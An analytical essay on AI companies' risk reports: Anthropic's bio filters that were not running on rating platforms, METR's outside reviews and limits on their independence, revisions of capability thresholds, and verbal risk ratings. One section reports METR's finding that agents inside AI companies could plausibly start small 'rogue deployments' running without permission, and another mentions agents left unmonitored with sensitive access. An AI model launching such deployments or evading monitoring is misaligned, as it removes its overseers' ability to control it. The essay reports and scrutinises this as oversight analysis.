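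METR returned in the autumn with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies adopted capability thresholds because capabilities are supposed to be easier to judge than risk, yet METR was more confident about the risk than about the threshold. This may be partly because a vague word like "low" is easier to agree with than a specific claim.

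Outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

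### Filters that were not running

The clearest error in Anthropic's ratings involved missing safeguards rather than probabilities. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Logging was also off, so reviewers had no record from which to notice the problem.

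In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as very low. It later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now says the risk in February was low rather than very low.

The February analysts may have been right about every route to the models that they considered, but they wrongly assumed, without checking, that they had considered them all. A numerical risk estimate would have contained the same mistake, as the reactor studies did when they left out the control-room failures at Three Mile Island. Someone could have found the gap by sending a harmless test message through every route and checking whether the filters responded.

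Anthropic then had a Claude model scan every message people had sent on these platforms during the period for misuse, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the safety-testing transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

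This is fairly reassuring, but only if the model flagged the right transcripts. Having people read a random sample of the unflagged ones would have given some idea of how many it missed. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, but said that finding it made other unknown gaps seem more likely. Raising the February rating was therefore reasonable even without any sign of harm.

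### Precaution at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely on capability thresholds, and both have revised them. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its main safety framework, choosing to handle it through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies had much the same evidence, so deciding which dangers need a threshold is a matter of judgment.

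OpenAI's 2025 revision also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

All three companies have sometimes added safeguards before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind took precautions the next month, after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached an early warning level for chemical, biological and similar weapons.

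Adding safeguards whenever a danger can't be ruled out works like a safety margin. A company that does this has less to gain from a generous reading of its tests, because an unclear result no longer exempts it from adding safeguards. The rule can also change decisions. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, which is evidence that its threshold was more than a formality. But "we can't rule it out" covers both a 1% chance and a 60% chance. As tests stop distinguishing between models, a company may have to say it about every new one, and outsiders will then learn very little from its threshold.

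### Reviewers who need the companies' cooperation

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest outside review so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

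METR disclosed limits on its independence. The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have told anyone. They could also remove or anonymise private details. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said its need for good working relationships had influenced such choices.

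The Gujarat trial suggests why this matters, since auditors there told the truth much more often when factories no longer chose or paid them. METR differs from those auditors in some ways, because it publishes its reasoning and has repeatedly criticised Anthropic. Still, a reviewer who can lose access has a reason to be mild, so METR's criticisms are more informative than its agreement.

Access also varied between reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the evidence that Anthropic chose to include in its internal report, so they could not have caught an omission like the missing filters unless the report mentioned it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and they kept all their conclusions.

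### Honest revision or gaming

Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds they wrote before anyone understood the technology. To tell an honest revision from gaming, it helps to know whether the company changed the threshold when a model was about to fail it, and whether it still reports the result under the old threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. By August, it covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models may therefore have crossed the old threshold, and changing the definition did not reduce the risk.

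The change looks like gaming, but "significantly help" is very loose, and Anthropic itself disclosed the fact that makes the change look bad, which a company trying to hide a failure would probably have left out. Whether the charge is fair depends on what happened to the safeguards. Under the February policy, Anthropic planned to apply its existing protections to more uses once a model crossed the threshold. The charge is fair if the new wording allowed Anthropic to avoid doing so, but if it extended the protections anyway, the new wording did little harm. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened biology safeguards on one public model in 2026, but this alone doesn't show that the new threshold was the reason.

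A larger change was to the policy's purpose. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop, and how its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

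Anthropic openly gave up the old commitment instead of pretending to meet it, so this isn't gaming. But outsiders now have less to hold the company to. Any company can make the same argument about its rivals, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Other revisions went against Anthropic's interest. Gaming can't easily explain why the company raised its misalignment rating even though it thought its arguments still supported the lower one, or why it corrected the February rating for weapons. Neither change seems to have hurt the company much, though. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly after the August report. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and suggest that a log of changes, with reasons, would help outsiders judge such changes.

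The companies that disclose most are the easiest to criticise. Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score of the twelve, at 34%, and the public knows about the missing filters because Anthropic reported them. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers several other awkward disclosures, such as AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A count of known failures is therefore a poor guide to which company is most dangerous. If disclosure brings only criticism, companies will learn to disclose less.

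### What a verbal rating leaves open

Rating risk in words avoids the most obvious kind of false precision, since nobody mistakes "low" for a measurement. But a scale with both "very low" and "low" still implies that someone can tell them apart, and Anthropic's senior staff could not agree which one applied. Ratings in words are also easy to game undetected. Over several reports, a company could let the meaning of "low" drift from less than 1 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 1,000 without changing its published rating.

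Ratings given in words can also make people complacent, as the Nimrod team's "Tolerable" did. There is little evidence on whether AI companies have become less careful because of their own ratings, since outsiders can rarely see how staff behave after a report comes out.

Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague and general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants companies and investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing it would help whether the risk rating is a word or a number, because evidence about a safeguard can show that it failed even if nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is.

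A probability of catastrophe would also be very hard to disprove, but companies could give probabilities for more common events. For example, in each risk report, Anthropic could estimate the chance that it will have to correct one of its ratings before the next report. It plans to publish these reports every three to six months, so ten would take two and a half to five years. If it gave a 10% chance each time and had to make a correction in four of the ten periods, readers would have good reason to distrust its estimates, because if they were right, the chance of corrections in four or more periods would have been only about 1%.
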